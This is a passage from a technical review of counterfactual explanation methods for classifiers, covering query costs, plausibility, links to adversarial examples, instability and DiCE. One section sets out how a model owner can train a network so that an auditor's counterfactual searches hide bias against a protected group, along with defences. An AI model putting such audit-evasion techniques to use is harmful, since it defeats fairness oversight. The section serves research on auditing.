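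Nelder-Mead keeps one more candidate than there are features, so it keeps three for the two-feature lender. Each move typically replaces the worst candidate with a point on the opposite side of the others. This usually takes only one or two queries, so the method is attractive when there are few features. An image with 784 features needs 785 candidates before the search can begin, and most moves then replace only one of them.

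Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed growing spheres for someone who can only query the model and has no data beyond the case to be explained, x0. The program samples points in a small ball around x0. If any of them belongs to another class, it halves the radius and samples again until none does, so as not to miss a nearer boundary. It then samples successive thin layers outwards until a point changes class. Finally, it tries to make the change sparser by restoring features to their original values, starting with the smallest change, as long as the new class holds. The method needs only class labels, so it works where a numerical gradient would be zero.

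The number of queries is the number of samples per layer times the number of layers needed to reach the boundary. For the refused applicant, the nearest approved point is about 13.4 units away (12 more income and 6 less debt). With layers 1 unit wide and the 10,000 samples per layer that Laugel and colleagues used, the search finds its first approval in the fourteenth layer, after 140,000 queries. Thinner layers locate the boundary more precisely, but halving their width roughly doubles the number of queries.

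Extra features make random search harder even if the boundary stays at the same distance, because fewer random directions point towards it. In 784 dimensions, a random step typically moves only about 1/28 of its length towards a flat boundary. The first sampled image to change class can therefore be several times farther from the original than the nearest image that would.

Laugel and colleagues applied the method to a random forest that predicts from 58 features whether a news article will be shared more than 1,400 times. For one article predicted to be unpopular, the counterfactual changed two features. It added 2,016 shares to the least-shared article that the news article referred to, and raised a measure of the news article's keyword popularity by 913. Across 11,893 test articles, 80% of the counterfactuals changed nine features or fewer.

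The TrustyAI toolkit uses tabu search. The program tries small changes to the best candidates so far, keeps those that score highest, and maintains a list of recent moves to avoid revisiting the same candidates. Its query count is the number of changes it tries per round times the number of rounds, so it depends largely on the stopping rule.

### Genetic search

Schleich and Zhang's GeCo starts from the original input and first tries changing one feature, or one group of related features, at a time. It creates 20 candidates per group, keeps the best 100, and then repeatedly adds further changes and combines good candidates. If a candidate is valid, meaning the model assigns it to the target class, its score is its distance from the original input, which lies between 0 and 1. Otherwise, its score is that distance plus 1, plus the amount by which its predicted probability of the target class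 falls short of 1. Lower scores are better, so every valid candidate ranks ahead of every invalid one. The search stops when the best five candidates are all valid and no new candidate has entered the top five.

By default, GeCo makes five new versions of each retained candidate for every group that the candidate has not yet changed. With 14 groups, this produces up to 6,500 new candidates per generation. Searches lasted three to five generations on average, and examined from 15,300 candidates on census data with 11 groups to 62,800 on insurance data with 29. The number of candidates examined grows with the number of groups, the population size and the number of generations. Distance to the boundary has no direct effect, but a counterfactual that needs many simultaneous changes takes more generations to find.

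For a single decision tree, GeCo took less than 300 milliseconds per explanation on average. Part of its speed comes from an optimisation that an auditor can't use because, as Schleich and Zhang acknowledge, it requires the model's code. If a group of candidates differs from the original only in age, GeCo can work out in advance everything in the model that doesn't depend on age, and for a tree this may leave only a few tests. Together, this optimisation and a more compact way of storing candidates made GeCo up to five times faster.

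### Choosing each query carefully

The searches above make little use of earlier queries. *ACE* instead fits a Gaussian process to every answer received so far. This statistical model predicts the output at untried points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. *ACE* then queries the point with the greatest expected improvement in the objective, and it needs only class labels to do this.

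One test compared *ACE* with growing spheres, BayCon (which also fits a stand-in model) and MOC (a genetic search) in explaining a random forest's decisions on 100 randomly chosen cases from each dataset. Each cell below gives the average number of queries, then the average distance, with each feature scaled by its spread.

| Dataset (features) | ACE | BayCon | MOC | Growing spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
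| Diabetes (8) | 72; 2.46 | 1,239; 2.04 | 1,753; 2.09 | 27,463; 3.20 |
| Breast cancer (9) | 67; 2.45 | 2,045; 2.42 | 890; 3.36 | 36,803; 2.62 |
| Software defects (21) | 57; 4.05 | 3,730; 2.57 | 1,104; 11.87 | 79,763; 9.59 |
| Blood donation (4) | 63; 1.83 | 1,091; 0.82 | 504; 1.80 | 30,633; 0.65 |

ACE used far fewer queries on all four datasets, but BayCon's counterfactuals were nearer on average. The difference in distance was tiny for the breast cancer data, but on the blood-donation data ACE's counterfactuals were more than twice as far away. The paper also ranks the methods by an overall score, which is less informative because it gives the query count a weight of 0.35, more than any other quality. Growing spheres did worst on purely categorical data. For one tic-tac-toe position, it reached a million queries in each of 100 runs without finding a counterfactual.

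*ACE* also turned an image of an 8 into a 9 with 59 queries, 50 of them for the starting sample. This shows that the number of pixels alone doesn't make thousands of queries necessary. But the result comes from one image and a two-class classifier, so 59 queries may not be enough for the 1,500 digit searches above.

The method in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* uses its queries to train a local model that imitates the black box. Validity levelled off after a small number of queries, and the method needed fewer queries than two rival methods. The reported totals cover only training and search, not any queries made when the method produces the final explanation.

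Most of these methods need more than query access. GeCo takes the permitted values of each feature from a dataset. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* doesn't read the training records, but it uses distance scales derived from them.

### Seconds, prices and rate limits

When the model runs on the same machine as the search, each query takes little time and the program can send queries in batches. On Van Looveren and Klaise's laptop, a step that used 1,568 queries to estimate the gradient took about 0.55 seconds, or a third of a millisecond per query. A step with a single query took about 0.005 seconds. The larger step made more than 1,500 times as many queries but took only about 100 times as long.

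Over a network, the same counts can determine whether a search is possible. *ACE* points out that the bank itself may rent its model from another company that charges for each query or limits their number. If the owner allowed ten queries per second and charged a tenth of a penny for each, the 8.1 million queries for loss A would take more than nine days and cost about £8,100. Loss E would take 78 seconds and cost 78 pence. GeCo's 15,300 candidates for a census case, which take a fraction of a second to check on a local decision tree, would take 25 minutes.

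If the owner limits only how quickly each answer comes back, the search time also depends on which queries must wait for earlier answers. A program can send all the queries for one numerical gradient, or for a whole layer of growing spheres, at once because none depends on another's answer. ACE uses each answer to choose the next query, so it must send them one at a time.

The search is still fast for small tables with few features, especially when gradients are available. Minimising the basic loss on the cancer data took under three seconds with gradients. Without gradients, the same search would need 165,000 queries, which would take about a minute at the digit classifier's speed. In the two-feature lender example, a hundred steps with numerical gradients need only 400 queries.

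The total number of queries also depends on how many decisions need explaining. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient XAI Techniques* that these methods solve a new optimisation problem for every case, whereas a trained generator can produce a counterfactual in one pass. Even with loss E, explaining 10,000 decisions would take about 7.8 million queries, nearly as many as a single search with loss A.

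## Why the nearest answer often looks unreal

Suppose a program values houses, in thousands of pounds, as

75 + 2 × floor area in m² + 50 × bedrooms

The owner of a three-bedroom house of 90 m² asks what would raise its valuation from £405,000 to above £500,000. The weighted absolute distance divides each change by that feature's median absolute deviation in the data, which is 20 m² for floor area and one for the number of bedrooms. Adding two bedrooms raises the valuation to £505,000 at a distance of 2. Enlarging the house without adding bedrooms would take at least 47.5 m² of extra floor area, a distance of about 2.4. An exact solver therefore returns a five-bedroom house with only 90 m² of floor area, which few people would build.

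The solver has found the right answer to the problem it was given. The objective favours the shortest route across the boundary, and no term in it depends on which combinations of features occur in real houses. The training data also contained little information about such a house. If every extra bedroom in the data came with another 25 m², a formula that adds 4 per square metre and nothing per bedroom would fit just as well as this one, but extra bedrooms alone would then add nothing to the valuation. The counterfactual therefore depends on how the model divides value between bedrooms and floor area, which could not be determined from the data.

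In an image, this can happen across hundreds of features. Suppose a greyscale photo has 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a linear classifier gives every pixel a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing each pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score adds 784 × 0.005, or 3.9, and leaves a faint haze. Painting a white stroke over 40 black pixels with positive weights adds 4.0. The Euclidean distance is 1.4 for the haze and 6.3 for the stroke, so the search returns the haze. Using absolute distance would favour changes to the pixels with the largest weights, but these may be isolated dots instead of parts of a stroke.

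Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, adds that real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and that images of different classes lie far apart. A point that is close to one image but in another class is therefore probably unlike any training image, and the classifier's output there is unreliable. Freiesleben expects less trouble in tables with few features, partly because a sparse change tends to leave the relationships between features intact. The house example is an exception, because changing only the number of bedrooms breaks its relationship with floor area.

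### The dispute over adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, usually a photo with noise too faint to see, altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Wachter and colleagues recognised that programs find such inputs by solving nearly the same problem as in a search for counterfactuals, and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought that attackers used unsuitable distance measures, which spread small changes over many features. They also warned that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so whether a counterfactual is a "possible world" matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. In their view, counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better describe what real images have in common.

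Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, made the comparison formal. One of the attacks they studied, DeepFool, moves an input against a linear model by

(shortfall in the score / squared length of the gradient) × gradient

For the invented lender, the shortfall is 15 and the gradient is (1, −0.5), whose squared length is 1.25. The attack therefore raises income by 12 and cuts debt by 6, exactly the counterfactual that plain squared distance gave. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the two methods agree in this way wherever the model is close to linear. (They name a finite weight on distance at which the answers coincide, but by their own formula the answers coincide only as that weight goes to zero.)

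Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on census and criminal justice data, ranking the features by how much each method changed them. The average rank correlation was 0.90 or higher between gradient-based counterfactuals and gradient-based attacks, and between the two methods that used a generative model. It was lower, down to 0.63, between a gradient-based method and a generative one. But they used Euclidean distance throughout and let every feature change, so the comparison left out the sparse distances and fixed features that usually distinguish a loan counterfactual from an attack.

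Researchers disagree about what it implies that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples share the same mathematics. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that the two are formally equivalent but argue that they differ in meaning. We can describe a change in income to an applicant in words, but not a change in 784 pixel values.

Freiesleben objects that a perfect classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The nearest image to a 3 that it classified as a 9 would really be a 9, so it would not be an adversarial example. On this account, an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. Freiesleben also mentions a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be the nearest input of another class, whereas an attacker may prefer a more distant one because it often fools other models too.

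Many of the researchers Freiesleben reviews distinguish explanations from attacks by purpose, since an explanation should reveal the change and an attack should hide it. Freiesleben agrees that the aims usually differ but rejects this as a definition, because an applicant can use an explanation to deceive the bank and an engineer can use an attack to understand a model. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to own two more pets than they do. The lender's model has mistakenly approved someone whose circumstances have not changed.

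The misclassification test requires a true label, which a search program doesn't have. The cramped five-bedroom house is both a counterfactual and an adversarial example if an experienced valuer would price it at £400,000, but only a counterfactual if the valuer would agree with the model's £505,000. An image that shows nothing recognisable has no true label, so by Freiesleben's definition it can't be adversarial, however useless it is as an explanation.

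### Counterfactuals that no training case supports

A classifier can also assign the target class to a small pocket of inputs that contains no training case. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path leads from it to a correctly classified training case of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. Their test looks for unjustified counterfactuals near a given input:

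1. Find the nearest training case that the model correctly places in another class, and sample points evenly from the ball around the input that just reaches it.
2. Keep the sampled points that the model places in that other class, and group together those that form a chain of short steps.
3. Count the group that contains the training case as justified.
4. Extend the sampling outwards in layers to see whether the remaining groups connect to training cases farther away. Any group that never does is unjustified.

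Between 29% and 81% of test inputs had some unjustified counterfactuals nearby, depending on the dataset and model. The rate was highest for a random forest trained on criminal justice records, where on average 27% of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified. On the Boston housing data, the rate was 63% with a random forest and 29% with a support vector classifier.

Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing methods, including growing spheres, on the inputs for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the criminal justice data, 94% to 98% of the returned counterfactuals were justified. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, only 67% of the counterfactuals from growing spheres were justified. Methods that went farther from the input did slightly better, presumably because they were less likely to stop in a pocket. Unjustified counterfactuals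 are common around many inputs, but on most of the datasets the methods seldom returned one.

Passing the test doesn't make a counterfactual realistic. A linear model has one unbroken region on each side of its boundary, so all its counterfactuals are justified. The five-bedroom house of 90 m² passes because enlarging it step by step leads to a real five-bedroom house without the valuation falling below £500,000. Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples satisfy their definition. The test detects counterfactuals in regions that aren't connected to any real example, but it misses those that are unrealistic because the model extrapolates a real pattern too far.

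### Adding plausibility to the objective

The autoencoder penalty in the contrastive explanation method was an early remedy. It is a soft constraint, so a large enough gain elsewhere in the objective can outweigh it. A small rebuilding error also shows only that the network can compress and restore an input, which is possible for rare inputs too. An autoencoder that stores bedrooms and floor area as two separate numbers would restore the cramped house perfectly. (The prototype term is also only a penalty.)

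A density constraint excludes rare counterfactuals. The search minimises distance among inputs that belong to the target class and have a probability density within that class of at least δ. For the house, a suitable δ rules out five bedrooms in 90 m². The nearest remaining answer might be four bedrooms in 113 m², valued at £501,000. This house is far more ordinary and only slightly farther away, at a distance of 2.15 instead of 2.

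The density is hard to estimate. Artelt and Hammer represented each class as a mixture of bell-shaped Gaussian distributions, solved a separate convex problem for each Gaussian, and kept the nearest answer. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, point out that someone has to choose the number of Gaussians in advance, that real data may not fit their shape, and that the approach is hard to apply with many features.

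Their own method, PPCEF, uses a normalising flow, a neural network that turns simple random noise into data through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, a program can trace any input back to the noise it would have come from and calculate how much the steps stretched the space around it. Stretching the space to twice its length in one direction halves the density. Since the density of the noise is known, the program can then calculate the density of the input.

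PPCEF then minimises

distance + λ × [max(0.5 + ε − p, 0) + max(δ − density, 0)]

where p is the probability of the target class and ε is a small margin. Both penalties disappear once the candidate meets its target, so with a large λ they act almost like hard constraints. In tests on two datasets, values of λ around 100 or more nearly always satisfied both.

Wielopolski and colleagues compared methods on several datasets, and the table gives some of their results for logistic regression. Each cell shows the share of counterfactuals above the density threshold, then the average absolute distance, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

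| Method | Law school | Credit (23 features) | Digits (64 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient search | 39%; 0.45 | 0%; 0.74 | 8%; 2.47 |
| Contrastive explanation method | 26%; 0.33 | 7%; 0.35 | 1%; 5.28 |
| Prototype method | 49%; 0.23 | 29%; 0.26 | 11%; 2.53 |
| Gaussian density constraint | 40%; 0.20 | no answers | 4%; 3.30 |
| PPCEF | 100%; 0.37 | 100%; 0.90 | 100%; 8.27 |

The threshold δ is the median density of the training data, so about half of the real cases would also fall below it, and a score of 49% on the law-school data doesn't indicate a problem. The scores near zero on the other two datasets do, because the counterfactuals there are clearly less typical than real cases. The Gaussian method scores low even though density is one of its constraints, probably because the comparison measures density with a flow, which can give different estimates from a mixture of Gaussians.

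That also gives PPCEF an advantage, since it maximises agreement with the kind of model later used to evaluate it. A separate measure, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, and should be near 1 for an ordinary point. PPCEF averaged 1.12 on the digits but about 65 million on the credit data, even though all of its counterfactuals there had passed the density test. Most other methods also got enormous values on the credit data, but a method that assembles counterfactuals from real records scored 1.10, so an ordinary result was possible.

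Plausible counterfactuals also tend to be farther from the original input. On the digits, PPCEF's are more than three times as far away as those of the basic search. PPCEF took 12 seconds for the whole set of credit cases, while the basic search took about 1,600, mainly because PPCEF processes all the cases together. But it needs a differentiable classifier, and it was tested only on purely numeric datasets.

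### Following a path through real cases

A plausible counterfactual may still be out of reach. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who are told to double their salary, which they may be unable to do without first gaining skills. Its method looks for both a counterfactual and a path to it, and every point on the path is a real case from the data.

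FACE first links every pair of cases within a distance ε of each other, except where the link would require a forbidden change, such as a lower age. The length of each link is its ordinary distance multiplied by a factor that grows as the density at its midpoint falls. With the factor Poyiadzi and colleagues used, −log(density), a link through a region of density 0.1 counts as 3.3 times as long as a link of the same distance through a region of density 0.5. FACE then selects the cases that the model places in the target class with enough confidence and that lie in dense enough regions. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds which of these cases has the shortest route from the original input.

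The owner of the 90 m² house might get a route through a three-bedroom house of 105 m² to a four-bedroom one of 120 m², but the result depends on ε. On a toy dataset, Poyiadzi and colleagues found no counterfactual at ε = 0.25, because too few cases were linked. They found good ones at 0.5, but at 2 the counterfactuals were poor because links could cross empty regions. In their only other test, they turned two handwritten zeros into eights, so there is little evidence of how well the method works in real applications.

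The route also doesn't show that anyone has moved along it, because each point is a different house or person, recorded once. A chain of similar applicants shows only that every intermediate state exists. A dataset in which income rises with age would contain many such chains, but an applicant could follow them only by growing older.

### Searching inside a generator

Another way to avoid unreal inputs is to search only among those that a generative model can produce. A variational autoencoder, one such model, encodes each input as a short list of numbers and can decode nearby lists into new, similar inputs. C-CHVAE, a method for tabular data, encodes the original input and looks for the smallest change to the resulting list that makes the decoded input switch class. If the decoder has learned how the number of bedrooms varies with floor area, the search is unlikely to return the cramped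 house.

The answer now depends on a second model. Decoding is inexact, so the input changes even before the search begins. If the decoder turns the 90 m² house into one of 96 m², 6 m² of any reported change has nothing to do with the valuation. The search also measures distance between lists of numbers without units, where a small step can mean a large change in the house. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Training* that the results of REVISE, a similar method, depend on the quality of the autoencoder. Using a generator also does not separate explanations from attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that, with the same generator and no fixed features, C-CHVAE's objective is identical to that of an existing attack that produces "natural" adversarial examples.

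For images, researchers have largely moved from autoencoders to diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The program adds noise to the original image until some of its detail is gone, then removes the noise while the classifier's gradient steers each step towards the target class. The user must also choose how much noise to add, because the picture can hardly change if there is too little and no longer resembles the original if there is too much.

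Guidance from the classifier can also go wrong. A classifier trained on clean images gives poor gradients on noisy ones, so some methods first estimate the final clean image. *FiRe* (2026) reports that errors in this estimate can make the gradients unstable, and that changes tend to spread beyond the part of the image that matters. Restricting changes to a fixed region reduces this spread, but the right region may shift as the image develops. Other diffusion methods also use text or extra labels, so part of their guidance comes from outside the classifier.

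### Does the picture describe the classifier or the generator?

A classifier might tell wolves from huskies only by whether there is snow in the background. A generator steered from "husky" to "wolf" may add snow, but it has also learned what wolves look like, so it may lengthen the muzzle and change the colour of the eyes. The resulting picture is realistic and the classifier labels it a wolf, but a viewer will probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier uses the muzzle.

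The picture is valid, but validity doesn't show which changes produced the result. A user can check by undoing the changes one at a time and querying the classifier after each. Putting back the husky's muzzle would leave the class unchanged, while removing the snow would reverse it. The user can also run the same generator on a second classifier that ignores snow. If the two pictures are nearly identical, most of what they show comes from the generator. The extreme case is classifier-free guidance, in which the diffusion model steers itself towards a class without any outside classifier. A picture made only this way shows what the generator has learned about wolves, even if the classifier being explained agrees with the label.

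An unrealistic counterfactual can be useful because it shows how the model behaves. The cramped five-bedroom house shows that the valuation program adds £50,000 for a bedroom even if the owner creates it by putting up a partition. A developer would want to know this, and so would an owner hoping to inflate a valuation. A method restricted to realistic houses would hide the flaw. The same holds for some adversarial examples. Freiesleben describes a theory by Ilyas and colleagues that these arise from patterns in the data that do predict the class but that people don't notice. If so, the strange picture reveals patterns the classifier uses that a natural-looking one may conceal.

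*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind *Counterfactual Training*, turns this defence into a method. The paper calls a counterfactual faithful if it is consistent with what the model has learned about the data, and plausible if it is consistent with the data themselves. To estimate what the model has learned, a program repeatedly moves inputs towards a higher score for the target class while adding random noise. A counterfactual is faithful if it resembles the results, and the method, ECCCo, adds a penalty that favours such counterfactuals. They look plausible only if the model has learned a realistic picture of the class.

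This notion of faithfulness has a weakness of its own. An ordinary classifier learns to separate classes and has no need to learn what typical members look like, so the collection may partly reflect how the sampling works. Laugel and colleagues concluded in 2019 that no satisfactory method explained a finished model in a way that was faithful both to the model and to the real data. When the model has learned something unrealistic, the two aims conflict, and the choice depends on the user. An applicant looking for recourse needs a plausible change. A developer or an auditor looking for faults should also see the nearest one, however odd. (Whether plausible counterfactuals help people understand a model is a separate question.)

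### Changing the classifier instead

If the classifier itself is the source of the unreal answers, retraining it can remove them without hiding anything. In the best-known method, adversarial training, a program alters each training input slightly to fool the model, then teaches the model to give the altered input its original label. In the 28-by-28 photo, a haze that moves the score by 3.9 would then count as an error, and the model would learn to rely less on many small weights. The search would have to find a larger change, which people are more likely to recognise. Altmeyer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which robust models gave more meaningful counterfactuals. In one, plausible counterfactuals were almost trivial to find after adversarial training of an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged.

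Their own method, counterfactual training, runs a counterfactual search while the model is still learning. In each round, the program takes a sample of training cases, picks a random target class for each, and searches by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps. It uses the results in two ways:

- Finished counterfactuals, which have reached the target class, serve as bad examples. The program compares each with a real case of that class and adjusts the model to raise the real case's score and lower the counterfactual's.
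- Unfinished counterfactuals, in which no feature has yet changed by more than a small limit, serve as adversarial examples. The model has to keep them in their original class.

For the valuation program, training would treat the cramped house as a bad example, lowering its score and raising the scores of real houses worth more than £500,000. As the counterfactuals become more realistic, the two adjustments begin to cancel out.

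The method can also make a model depend less on features that people can't change. If age is protected, the program ignores any difference in age between the counterfactual and the real case, so the model has to separate the classes by other features. Altmeyer and colleagues proved that this lowers the protected feature's relative influence on a linear classifier, under strong assumptions about the data, including that the features are uncorrelated within each class.

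They tested the method on nine datasets, comparing each trained network with an ordinary one. The table shows results for the five non-synthetic datasets. Implausibility is the average distance from a counterfactual to real cases of the target class. The last column gives the share of searches that reached the target class before and after, with no features protected.

| Dataset | Change in implausibility | Change in distance with protected features | Validity |
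|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | −0.2% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) | 99% to 68% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% to 100% |
| Credit card default | −10% | +18% | 100% to 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% to 94% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100% to 100% |

The gains in plausibility on real data are consistent but modest. The largest gain overall, 59%, came from an artificial dataset of concentric circles. A second measure, which compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the real cases, improved by 25% to 63% on the four real tables. It got worse by 70% on the digits, but the standard error of 218 points is too large to tell whether there was a real change in either direction. Altmeyer and colleagues used ECCCo both to train the models and to test them, so the gains might be smaller with other search methods.

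The trained networks resisted attacks much better, and in most cases they were about as accurate as before on unaltered data. The main exception was Give Me Some Credit, where accuracy fell substantially and the influence of age rose, even though age was the protected feature. On the credit card data, the influence of age fell to zero. Other features can still act as proxies for a protected one, as years of employment can for age.

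The fall in validity matters most to the people who would get no answer. Altmeyer and colleagues expect this fall because the training removes nearby but unrealistic counterfactuals, and they note that longer searches can recover some of the loss. Part of the gain in plausibility may come from adversarial training alone. When they kept only the adversarial part of their objective, plausibility still improved on most datasets, although the full objective was more consistent.

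Counterfactual training takes longer than ordinary training, but using it for only the second half of training also brought improvements, so an owner might be able to apply it to an existing model, though an auditor who can only query the model can't. The method also can't explain decisions the old model has already made. If a lender retrains its model after refusing someone, a counterfactual from the new model may be realistic without explaining why the old one refused them.

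## Why the answer changes with the start, the input or the model

Retraining a model may change the counterfactual an applicant receives. Even with the same model, the counterfactual can change with the starting point, because a gradient search follows the slope from there. Suppose a model with one feature assigns the target class to values of −1 or less and 1.5 or more. Its score for that class is lowest at 0.1 and rises steadily in both directions. A search from 0.05 goes left and stops at −1, a distance of 1.05. A search from 0.15 goes right and stops at 1.5, a distance of 1.35, even though the counterfactual at −1 is only 1.15 away.

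The point 1.5 is a local minimum, so small moves from it don't lower the objective, although a better solution exists elsewhere. Raising λ doesn't help, because it makes the slope at 0.15 steeper without changing its direction. Smaller steps and longer runs also end at 1.5.

The usual remedy is to search from several random points and keep the nearest result. A start chosen at random between −1 and 1.5 has about a 44% chance of falling below 0.1, so at least one of five searches has a 94% chance of reaching −1. But five searches take about five times as long as one. In a model with many features, nobody knows how many local minima there are, so no number of restarts can prove that the best result is the nearest counterfactual. Random starts also mean that two applicants with identical records can get different answers. Fixing the random seed makes the answer repeatable, but the search may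 still miss the nearest counterfactual.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, trace unstable answers to four causes: changes in the input, changes in the model, randomness in the search, and settings such as λ and the step size. In their example, two applicants have similar finances, but one needs a small pay rise and the other needs a degree and a better job. An applicant may also work towards one counterfactual and then receive a very different one, which wastes the earlier effort.

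### Exact answers move too

An exact solver would find −1 from 0.15, but its answer also jumps, at 0.25, halfway between −1 and 1.5. It returns −1 from 0.24 and 1.5 from 0.26, so the advice reverses, but the distance is 1.24 both times. Moving the input can never change the distance to the nearest counterfactual by more than the length of the move. A gradient search has no such limit, and the distance to the counterfactual it finds jumps from 1.10 to 1.40 as the starting point crosses 0.1.

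Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how far the nearest counterfactual moves when random noise changes the input. For a linear classifier with d features and noise of variance 1 in each, they proved that the average squared distance between the old and new counterfactuals is d − 1. The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so noise perpendicular to the boundary doesn't move it, while noise in the other d − 1 directions moves it by the same amount as the input. The distance therefore grows with the number of features, which they call a curse of dimensionality.

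This result is less worrying than it sounds because the recommended change, which is the difference between the counterfactual and the input, shifts by an average squared distance of only 1, however many features there are. The input itself moves by an average squared distance of d, slightly more than the counterfactual does.

In one set of experiments, counterfactuals that had to lie in a dense region of the target class moved less than the nearest ones. With a softmax classifier, the median shift fell sharply on wine data, from 10.2 to 1.9, but only slightly on breast-cancer data, from 24.0 to 22.5, and on handwritten digits, from 53.7 to 48.8.

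### A model trained to exploit the starting point

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model's owner can create such jumps on purpose. Suppose a lender wants to favour men but expects an auditor to compare how far refused men and refused women are from approval. The lender trains a network together with δ, a small, fixed change to the input. Searches that start from the applicants' real records give similar distances for both groups. But when the lender adds δ to a man's record before searching, the search reaches a different local minimum, much closer to his real record. In one illustration, δ adds half a year to the man's age.

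The training has two stages:

1. The program adjusts the network and δ together, so that the network predicts accurately, δ stays small, and adding δ to a refused man's record nearly produces an approval.
2. It then fixes δ and adjusts only the network, so that ordinary searches give both groups similar distances while searches from the altered records end close to the real ones.

For the second stage, the program has to know how the end point of a search moves when a weight w in the network changes. If G is the search objective and x its end point, the gradient of G is zero at x, and differentiating that condition gives

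change in x per unit of w = −(∂²G/∂x²)⁻¹ × ∂²G/∂w∂x

For example, let the model's output be x + w, with an original input of 0, a target of 1 and λ = 1. With squared distance, G = (x + w − 1)² + x². The second derivative of G in x is 4 and the mixed derivative in x and w is 2, so the end point moves by −2/4 = −0.5 per unit of w. This agrees with the exact solution, x = (1 − w)/2. The formula uses only the end point, so it works for any search method.

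Slack and colleagues trained a separate network against each of four search methods. One of their datasets, Communities and Crime, uses 99 features to describe American communities, and the networks predict whether a community has violent crime. The protected group is communities where most residents are Black. The table gives average distances to a low-risk prediction.

| Search method | Protected group | Other communities | Other communities, with δ | Reduction |
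|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times |
| The same with an elastic net | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times |

In the other dataset, German Credit, women were the protected group and the search could change seven features. The reductions there were between 1.8 and 2.2 times, though these figures are less certain because the printed averages don't match the printed ratios for two of the four methods. Slack and colleagues think the manipulation was easier on the crime data because it has more features.

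Part of the effect arises because the manipulation makes ordinary searches worse. With an unmodified network and Wachter and colleagues' method, the average distances in the crime data were 22.7 for the protected group and 19.1 for the others, and adding δ gave no advantage. The manipulated network raised both averages above 35, but adding δ greatly shortened the distance for one group. Compared with the unmodified network, that group's distance fell by a factor of about 11 rather than 20. The manipulated networks for the crime data were between 77.9% and 81.1% accurate, against 81.2% for the unmodified one, so checking accuracy alone would be unlikely to reveal the manipulation.

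Slack and colleagues tried three defences on the crime data, mainly with Wachter and colleagues' method:

- **Different starts.** Starting from the average of the positively classified cases left a reduction of 16.9 times. Random starts lowered it to 4.3, and adding noise to the original input lowered it to 1.2. The network in the noise test was only 75.3% accurate.
- **Fewer features.** They removed features from the search ten at a time, going from 99 to 59. The short routes disappeared, with little effect on accuracy.
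- **Smaller networks.** With a quarter of the parameters, the reduction shrank substantially, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%.

Noise is the easiest of these for an auditor to use, because it requires no change to the model. The auditor can repeat the search from several slightly altered copies of a record and keep the counterfactual nearest to the original. An exact solver would also expose the manipulation, since it could not return a counterfactual at a distance of 35 when one exists at 1.8. But these networks have four layers of 200 units, which makes them much larger than the networks for which exact solvers reliably find the nearest counterfactual.

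The manipulator also has to know which search the auditor will run. Slack and colleagues argue that this is realistic because agencies often publish their tests, but they did not check whether a network trained against one search method also fools another.

### Asking for several answers at once

The existence of several answers can also help the applicant, and Wachter and colleagues recommended offering more than one. Mothilal and colleagues designed DiCE to find k counterfactuals together by minimising

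average prediction loss + 0.5 × average distance from x0 − 1.0 × det(K)

K is a square table with a row and a column for each counterfactual. Each entry is 1/(1 + the distance between the two counterfactuals), and det(K) is the table's determinant, which measures diversity. With two counterfactuals at a distance t from each other, it equals

1 − 1/(1 + t)²

For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and 0.96 at a distance of 4. It never exceeds 1, so moving them farther apart soon adds little. In a larger set, two identical counterfactuals make the determinant 0 however different the others are.

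The weights in the objective determine how far apart the counterfactuals end up. If one is fixed and the other can only increase the gap t between them by moving farther from x0, then with k = 2, each extra unit of distance adds 0.25 to the objective. The diversity term subtracts 2/(1 + t)³ per unit, so the two effects balance at t = 1. Doubling the diversity weight increases the gap to only about 1.5, while cutting it to a quarter of its original value reduces the gap to about 0.26.

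Mothilal and colleagues chose the weights by grid search and used the same ones for every applicant, because they thought varying them between people would be problematic. The user still has to choose k. DiCE also starts every counterfactual at a random point, so a second run can return a different set.

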